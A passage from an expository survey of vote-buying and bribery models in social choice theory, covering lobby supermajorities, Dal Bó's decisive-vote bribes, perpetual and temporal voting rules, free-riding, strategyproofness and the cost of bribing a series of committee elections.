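Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, give a compact version of the model. Lobby A wants a bill to pass and makes offers to the legislators first. Lobby B wants to stop it, sees A's offers and then makes its own. Each legislator accepts the better offer, taking into account any dislike of the bill, and the lobbies pay only for votes that go their way.

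Suppose there are seven legislators, each of whom needs 20 to make up for voting for the bill, and stopping the bill is worth 60 to B. Buying four legislators for 20 each would cost A 80, but B could then win one back for almost nothing and defeat the bill. A has to pay enough that B would need to spend at least 60 to defeat it. If A buys four votes, B needs to win back only one, so A must pay each legislator 60 on top of the 20, for a total of 320. If A buys six votes, B has to win back three, so A needs to pay each legislator only 20 extra, for a total of 240.

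The table also shows the total cost to A if the legislators are indifferent to the bill, or if each needs 40:

| Votes A buys | Votes B must win back | Extra payment to each | Total if legislators are indifferent | Total if each needs 20 | Total if each needs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 240 | 320 | 400 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 150 | 250 | 350 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | 105 | 245 | 385 |

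A spends least by buying all seven votes in the first case, six in the second and five in the third. A bare majority is cheapest only if each legislator needs at least 90. A buys a smaller coalition when the legislators dislike the bill more, and a larger one when B is willing to pay more.

A should also make every legislator in the coalition equally expensive for B to win back. If some were cheaper, B would bribe those, and A would have wasted the extra money it paid the others. When A can afford the cheapest safe coalition, B gives up and pays nothing. An observer would then see A paying six legislators when it needed four, and B paying none, and might conclude that A had wasted its money.

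Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, used a counterexample to show that Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the counterexample and repaired the result by assuming that the winning lobby does not pay every member of its coalition.

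A more basic objection is that nothing forces lobbies to take turns. Groseclose and Snyder answered that defenders of the status quo can often respond last, because a new bill has to beat the existing law. Fehrler and Schneider tested sequential and simultaneous bribing in a laboratory, with people playing the lobbies and a fixed rule deciding the legislators' votes. When the lobbies took turns, the first one bought supermajorities, and their size mostly changed in the predicted direction, but the exact numbers and sizes of the bribes did not match the predictions well. When both lobbies moved at once, the theory's predictions were less accurate, but many of them still held. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) applied a similar approach to general elections, where two parties bid in turn for votes with cash or with promises that depend on who wins.

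### Paying for the decisive vote

Groseclose and Snyder's legislators care how they themselves vote. If voters care only about the result, a briber without rivals may be able to buy a committee for almost nothing. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it at a very low price and build on it, and needs two of their three votes. The sale would cost each neighbour the equivalent of $10,000.

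The developer promises each of them one cent for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour then faces these outcomes:

| The other two neighbours | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| both vote no | 0 | one cent |
| one votes yes | 0 | −$10,000 + $10,000 + one cent = one cent |
| both vote yes | −$10,000 | −$10,000 + one cent |

Voting yes is better by one cent in every row, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer pays three cents for a decision that costs the neighbours $30,000. The price of a vote depends on how the others vote, which the price functions of shift bribery cannot represent.

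Talking to each other does not help the neighbours, because each gains by voting yes whatever the others promise. The sale goes through even if it is worth only $1,000 to the developer. If one person owned the land and stood to lose $30,000, the developer would have to pay at least that much. The scheme works for a committee of any size under any rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer has to compensate everyone.

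Dal Bó offers this as one explanation of why interest groups seem to gain so much by spending so little. In one set of American figures, the benefits were worth around 10,000 times what the groups had spent. But the result depends on strong assumptions. The neighbours must believe the promise of $10,000, although a secret and possibly illegal promise is hard to enforce. There must also be no second bidder, or at least some cost that keeps one away.

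Several ordinary institutions raise the price:

- **Simpler bribes.** If the developer can reward neighbours only for their own votes, or only for the overall result, two of them need full compensation, which costs about $20,000.
- **Accountability.** Suppose each yes vote costs a neighbour $1,000 in reputation, whatever the result. The developer then has to pay all three for this, or $3,000 in total. A legislator who may lose the next election over a bad vote is in a similar position.
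- **Agreements among voters.** The neighbours could agree in advance that anyone who votes yes must pay the others. This requires money and a way to enforce the agreement, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose in legislatures.
- **A right to demand unanimity.** If any neighbour can change the rule to unanimity before the vote, the developer has to compensate all three. If the change itself needs everyone's consent, the developer can block it by compensating one neighbour, for about $10,000.

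Secret ballots stop a briber from paying for individual votes, but they also prevent constituents from punishing a representative who sells a vote. Dal Bó therefore argues for secret ballots in general elections, where voters are not accountable to anyone, and for public votes in legislatures, where accountability does more than secrecy to raise the price of a vote.

A briber may not need such elaborate promises if voters are unsure how the others will vote. In an example from *Buying voters* (2024), each of three committee members dislikes a proposal by a private amount, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The briber offers everyone the same sum for a yes vote. A member who dislikes the proposal by v takes the money if it exceeds v multiplied by the chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes. If everyone whose dislike is below a cutoff v votes yes, that chance is 2v(1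 − v). The product, 2v²(1 − v), is at most 8/27, so offering each member slightly more than that guarantees that all three accept, for a total of about 8/9.

If the briber approached only two members, each would be decisive whenever the other accepted, so the briber would have to offer each of them 1, or 2 in total, to guarantee both votes. Bribing a third member as well cuts the total cost by more than half, even without a rival lobby, because each member then thinks their own vote is less likely to be decisive. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a related working paper, connects this with the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who tried to bribe jurors and, according to a witness, wanted each one to believe that the others were already bought.

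The same kind of contract can also help a group if the voters make it among themselves. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, lets voters promise one another payments that depend on the result. The intended application is software agents that make joint plans, such as self-driving vehicles. In one example, five agents choose between a new plan and a default, and the plan needs everyone's consent:

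| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Value of the plan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Value of the plan after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Agent 5 pays 2 to agent 1 and 1 each to agents 3 and 4 if the plan goes ahead. Nobody is then worse off than under the default, and no group can do better by making a different agreement.

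Kavner proved that when a decision needs everyone's consent, such a stable agreement always exists and leads to the outcome with the highest total value. Since nobody can be outvoted, whoever wants a change has to compensate everyone who would lose by it. The existence proof covers only decisions by consensus. Under a wide class of other rules, including majority voting, any stable agreement must still lead to the highest total, because otherwise the whole group could agree on a better outcome and share the gain.

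## 2020 to 2026: elections repeated over time

The campaigns that Koutecký and Talmon studied have several rounds of payments but end in a single vote. Many groups vote repeatedly. For example, a faculty council makes several decisions a year, and a club elects a new board every spring. Since 2020, researchers have studied such series under the names "perpetual voting" and "temporal voting". In a series, a briber has to decide whom to pay and when. The decision is harder if one round's result affects the next, as it does under many of the rules designed for this setting.

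### Rules that compensate earlier losers

*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) gives the standard definition of temporal voting. The same voters approve candidates in each of a fixed number of rounds, and each round elects one winner, like a committee election with one seat. A candidate may win more than once.

Suppose four friends go out to dinner every week. Three always want pizza and the fourth always wants noodles, so a majority vote chooses pizza every time. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a remedy proposed by Martin Lackner, who introduced perpetual voting in 2020. Each voter's weight is 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of earlier rounds in which their choice won, and the option with the greatest total weight wins. Pizza wins the first dinner by 3 to 1 and the second by 1½ to 1. The third is a tie at 1 each.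 If the tie goes to pizza, noodles win the fourth dinner by 1 to ¾.

This rule is called Perpetual PAV because its weights come from proportional approval voting. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, compared it with other rules on three criteria:

- Bounded dry spells: no voter has to wait longer than a fixed number of rounds for a result they like.
- Independence of uncontroversial decisions: adding a unanimous vote to the series does not change any other result.
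- Simple proportionality: if n voters with unchanging tastes vote n times, a group of j like-minded voters gets its way j times.

| Rule | Bounded dry spells | Independence of uncontroversial decisions | Simple proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | no | yes | no |
| Perpetual PAV | no | no | yes |
| Perpetual Reset | yes | no | no |
| Exponential Rule | yes | yes | no |
| Perpetual Consensus | yes | yes | yes |

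Under Perpetual Reset, a voter's weight rises by 1 after each loss and returns to 1 after a win. The longest possible dry spell with n voters is 2n − 3 rounds, which is five for the four friends. Perpetual Consensus meets all three criteria, but its weights are harder to calculate and explain.

The second criterion matters because whoever sets the agenda could use a unanimous vote to change a later result. Suppose the friends vote unanimously on something else just before the fourth dinner. Each pizza lover's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/5, and the noodle lover's falls from 1 to 1/2. Pizza then wins again, by 3/5 to 1/2, although nobody has changed their mind or taken any money.

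### Opposing a sure winner

Compensating losers also gives voters a reason to appear less satisfied than they are. In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) define free-riding as opposing a candidate whom the voter likes and who will win anyway.

For example, suppose four voters use Perpetual PAV and all approve a in the first round. In the second round, voters 1 and 2 approve b, voters 3 and 4 approve a, and ties go to a. If everyone votes honestly, each voter has weight 1/2 in the second round, so a wins the tie. If voter 1 instead votes for b in the first round, a still wins that round by 3 to 1, but voter 1 keeps a weight of 1. Then b wins the second round by 1½ to 1, and voter 1 likes both winners.

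Lackner and colleagues proved that voters can benefit from free-riding under all but one rule in two large families. Rules in the first family give voters less weight as their satisfaction grows. Rules in the second rank voters from least to most satisfied and give each place in the ranking its own weight. The exception is approval voting on each issue separately, which does not compensate voters who lose on other issues.

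Free-riding can also backfire. In the next example, five voters use the sequential egalitarian rule, which in each round picks the candidate that leaves the least satisfied voter as well off as possible. Ties go to candidate a.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | b | a | b | b | b |
| Voter 2 | b | a | a | b | a |
| Voter 3 | b | a | a | c | b |
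| Voter 4 | a | a | b | a | b |
| Voter 5 | a | a | b | a | b |
| Winner if all are honest | a | a | a | b | b |
| Winner if voter 1 votes for b in round 2 | a | a | b | a | a |

If voter 1 votes honestly, they like three of the results. After three rounds, voter 1 is the only voter with a single success, so the rule has to choose b in round 4. If voter 1 free-rides, the rule compensates them a round earlier, in round 3. Voters 1, 2 and 3 are then tied for the fewest successes, no candidate can help all three, and the remaining ties go to a. Voter 1 then likes only two of the results.

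The leximin rule considers all rounds together and helps the least satisfied voter first, then the next, and so on. Under this rule, free-riding can never hurt the free-rider, but finding the winners is NP-hard, as it is under nearly all other rules that consider all rounds together. Under the round-by-round rules, the winners are easy to compute, but it is hard to tell whether free-riding will help, and the voter would also need to know everyone's later votes. Lackner and colleagues acknowledge that modern solvers can often handle NP-hard problems, but argue that free-riding appeals to voters because it is simple, and that voters who can solve hard problems have no reason to limit themselves to free-riding. In their simulations, free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was significant.

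### Which rules resist false ballots

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get more results they like by voting dishonestly. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024) showed in *Temporal Elections* that approval voting in each round is strategyproof. A ballot in one round doesn't affect the other rounds, and within a round a false ballot can only help candidates the voter dislikes or hurt those they like.

They also proved that no deterministic rule that always maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied voter is strategyproof, even if everyone approves exactly one candidate per round. Suppose three voters all want x in the first round and three different candidates in the second. The rule chooses x and then one voter's favourite. If either of the other voters had pretended to want a different candidate in the first round, x would still have won it, but the rule would have had to choose that voter's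 favourite in the second.

Under a weaker standard, a false ballot must not improve either the worst or the best result that a voter could get. Rules that maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied voter fail even this test if voters may approve nobody in some rounds. Suppose there are two voters and two rounds, and the rule favours voter 1 when it cannot satisfy both. Voter 1 likes every candidate in the first round and only x in the second. If voter 1 votes honestly, the rule may give the second round to voter 2, because voter 1 is already satisfied with the first. If voter 1 claims to like nobody in the first round, x wins the second, and voter 1 likes both results whatever voter 2 does. If everybody has to approve somebody in every round, such a rule can pass the test, provided it breaks ties by a suitable fixed order of voters.

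Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, also assume that every voter approves somebody in every round. They call a rule online strategyproof if a false ballot never gives a voter a better result in the same round. Every weighted rule has this property if a win never raises a voter's weight and a loss never lowers it, and Perpetual PAV is one such rule. Equal Shares and a perpetual version of Phragmén's rule also have it. The property protects a group against false ballots if its members care only about the current decision, but none of these compensating rules is known to prevent lies that benefit a voter in later rounds.

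An example with Equal Shares shows how such a lie works. Three voters each have 1 unit of imaginary money for four rounds, and each winner costs ¾. They want the same winner in each of the first three rounds and three different ones in the fourth. If all are honest, each pays ¼ in each of the first three rounds and has only ¼ left, so nobody can afford a winner in the fourth. If the third voter pretends to disagree in rounds 2 and 3, the other two pay for those winners. The third voter then has ¾ left to buy the fourth winner, and likes all four results instead of three.

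Strategic ballots can also weaken the guarantees that these rules give to groups. One guarantee is that if a fifth of the voters agree in five rounds, they get at least one result that some of them like. A single strategic voter cannot break it, since a voter lies only to get an extra result they like, and that result counts for the group. A stronger, proportional guarantee gives the same group at least ten such results if it agrees in 50 rounds. A single strategic voter can break this one, and the possible damage grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

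In 2026, Borodin and Lueger knew of no rule that is both strategyproof and fully proportional. They considered it reasonable to conjecture that none exists, because a computer-assisted proof had already shown that no rule for electing committees by approval ballots can be both. They showed that a rule called Serial Dictator is strategyproof and falls short of full proportionality by at most a constant, however many rounds there are. The name suggests that voters take turns deciding alone. If so, a fifth of the voters decide about a fifth of the rounds, and nobody gains by lying.

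However, such a rule would be easy to bribe, since the briber would need to pay only the voter whose turn it is. Approval voting also resists false ballots, yet the cheapest bribe under it is usually easy to find. Strategyproofness means that voters gain nothing by lying on their own account, but an outside payment gives them a reason to.

Borodin and Lueger mention two applications in artificial intelligence. Some systems combine the answers of several language models over a series of decisions. In "virtual democracy", machine-learning models vote on people's behalf when there are too many votes for people to cast themselves.

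### One budget for a series of elections

Nobody seems to have published a model in which an outside briber has a single budget for a series of committee elections. The closest model is the online one of Hemaspaandra and colleagues, where voters come one after another in a single election. The problem is easy to state as an extension of the one-round problem of Bredereck and colleagues.

Let there be T rounds, and let the briber want the preferred candidate p to win a seat in at least r of them. Let sᵢₜ be the number of places p moves up in voter i's ranking in round t, and πᵢₜ(sᵢₜ) the price. The briber's problem is to

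minimise the sum of πᵢₜ(sᵢₜ) over all voters i and rounds t

subject to the condition that p belongs to a winning committee in at least r rounds.

The problem splits into separate one-round problems if each round's result depends only on that round's votes and a payment in one round does not affect the votes or prices in another. Let cₜ be the cost of the cheapest successful bribe in round t. Any plan spends at least cₜ in each round that p wins, so the cheapest way to win r rounds is to buy the r rounds with the smallest cₜ. If a seat costs 2, 5 and 3 in three rounds and the briber wants two seats, the total cost is 2 + 3 = 5.

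In this case, a series is about as hard to bribe as its individual rounds. Under SNTV and Bloc, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the minimum cost. Under k-Borda, a method that spends at most twice the minimum in each round also spends at most twice the minimum overall, if the briber buys the r rounds where the method's bribes are cheapest. The problem becomes harder if some seats are worth more than others, say because one committee controls a larger budget, since choosing which seats to buy is then a knapsack problem.

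### Payments with a lasting effect

The second condition fails if a bribed voter keeps the new ranking. In the five-voter election, winning one of the two seats costs 2 under Bloc or k-Borda. If the voters are otherwise the same in every round, winning one seat in each of three rounds costs 6 when votes revert after each election, 4 when the change lasts two rounds, and 2 when it lasts all three. A cash payment for a ballot probably works only once, while a good argument may change a voter's mind for years. A campaign that wants all three seats could therefore pay up to three times as much for a lasting change as for one that lasts a single election.

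Lasting changes also make it important to plan ahead. Suppose the five voters elect one committee of two by k-Borda and later another by Bloc. If votes reverted after the first election, winning p a seat on both committees would cost 4. If changes last, the briber can pay v1 and v3 to move p up one place each, which wins the k-Borda seat for 2, and then pay v4 to move p up one place, which wins the Bloc seat. The total is 3. The briber could also win the k-Borda seat for 2 by paying v2 and v3 to move p up one place each. But this only moves p from fourth to third in both votes, which earns no points under Bloc, so the Bloc seat would cost another 2, for a total of 4.

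A series of elections can be hard to bribe even when each round is easy. Suppose p faces one rival in each round, the number of voters is odd, and some voters change sides between rounds. A payment of 1 wins a voter over for the whole series. To win any one round, the briber only has to count the missing votes. To win every round as cheaply as possible, the briber has to find the smallest group of voters who together make up the shortfall in each round. This is the lobbying problem of Christian and colleagues with rounds in place of issues, so it is W[2]-complete when parameterized by the number of voters bought.

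Suppose the five issues in the earlier lobbying example with six voters are rounds. The briber then needs six payments if votes revert, but only two, to voters 2 and 3, if the change lasts. As with lobbying, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of rounds, and the solver that quickly handled the German parliament's votes would probably handle most series too. The briber's bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how people will vote in elections years away.

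### Payments under rules that compensate losers

The first condition fails under rules such as Perpetual PAV, where it matters when the briber pays. Suppose that in each of three rounds, three voters approve a and two approve p. The briber can pay one of a's supporters to vote for p in a single round, after which that voter goes back to a. The table shows the weighted scores of a and p:

| Payment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rounds p wins |
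|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 to 2 | 1½ to 2 | 1½ to 1 | 1 |
| one voter in round 1 | 2 to 3 | 2½ to 1 | 1⅓ to 1 | 1 |
| one voter in round 3 | 3 to 2 | 1½ to 2 | 1 to 1½ | 2 |

The payment in round 1 is wasted. It wins p that round, but p's supporters then lose half their weight, so p loses round 2, which it would have won without a bribe. The same payment in round 3 gives p a second win. Under approval voting without weights, two wins would cost 2 regardless of timing.

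The briber may also be able to help p by changing a vote in a round where p is not standing. Suppose all five voters approve x in one round, so each voter's weight falls to 1/2. In the next round, three support a and two support p, so a wins by 1½ to 1. If one of p's supporters had opposed x, x would still have won, but that supporter would have kept a weight of 1 and p would have tied with a. This is free-riding, and the supporter gains from it, so a campaign may only have to suggest it. The price functions of shift bribery cannot represent this change because they cover only changes in p's own position.

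Most of these rules use approval ballots. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) covers ranked ballots, the type for which shift bribery was first defined.

### Committees that rotate or keep their members

Other models link the rounds by limiting how committees may change. In the successive committees model that Bredereck and others proposed in 2020, people vote once and the rule chooses a series of committees of the same size. Jain and Kaczmarczyk (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Electing Successive Committees*, give the example of a three-day workshop for teenagers that needs three counsellors a day. To avoid fatigue, each counsellor may serve on at most two days, which must be consecutive.

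Under a limit of this kind, where nobody may sit on more than f committees, no budget will get p onto f + 1 of them. But the limit also makes a first seat cheaper, because the strongest candidates cannot sit on every committee. Suppose the five voters choose two chairs who will serve one after the other, nobody may serve twice, and the rule maximises the two chairs' total Borda points. Then p only has to finish in the top two, which costs 2, while winning a single election for chair costs 3.

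Finding the best series of committees is easy when the aim is the highest total of approvals or Borda points. Making the weakest committee as strong as possible is NP-hard even with three seats per committee and no repeated service, because the candidates must then be divided into trios of nearly equal strength. Jain and Kaczmarczyk found an algorithm for this problem whose running time roughly doubles with each extra candidate, whatever the limit on repeated service. With 20 candidates, the doubling gives a factor of about a million (2²⁰), so a briber could still test many bribes.

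Some organisations prefer to keep experienced members. *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* studies two-stage elections in which voters may change their approvals between the stages. Among the committees that tie for the win in the second stage, the organisation wants the one that shares the most members with the first-stage committee. Under approval voting, this committee is easy to find by giving tied places to sitting members first. Under every other rule in a large family that includes PAV and the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant, finding it is hard, even if only one approval has changed.

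Keeping sitting members when there is a tie makes later seats cheaper for the briber. In the five-voter election under Bloc, it costs 3 to put p in every winning committee, which leaves a and p as the only winners. If the votes then return to what they were, the briber can pay v1 and v4 to each move p up one place in the next election, so that a, c and p tie for the two seats. The sitting members a and p keep their seats, so p's second term costs 2. Three guaranteed terms cost 7 instead of 9.
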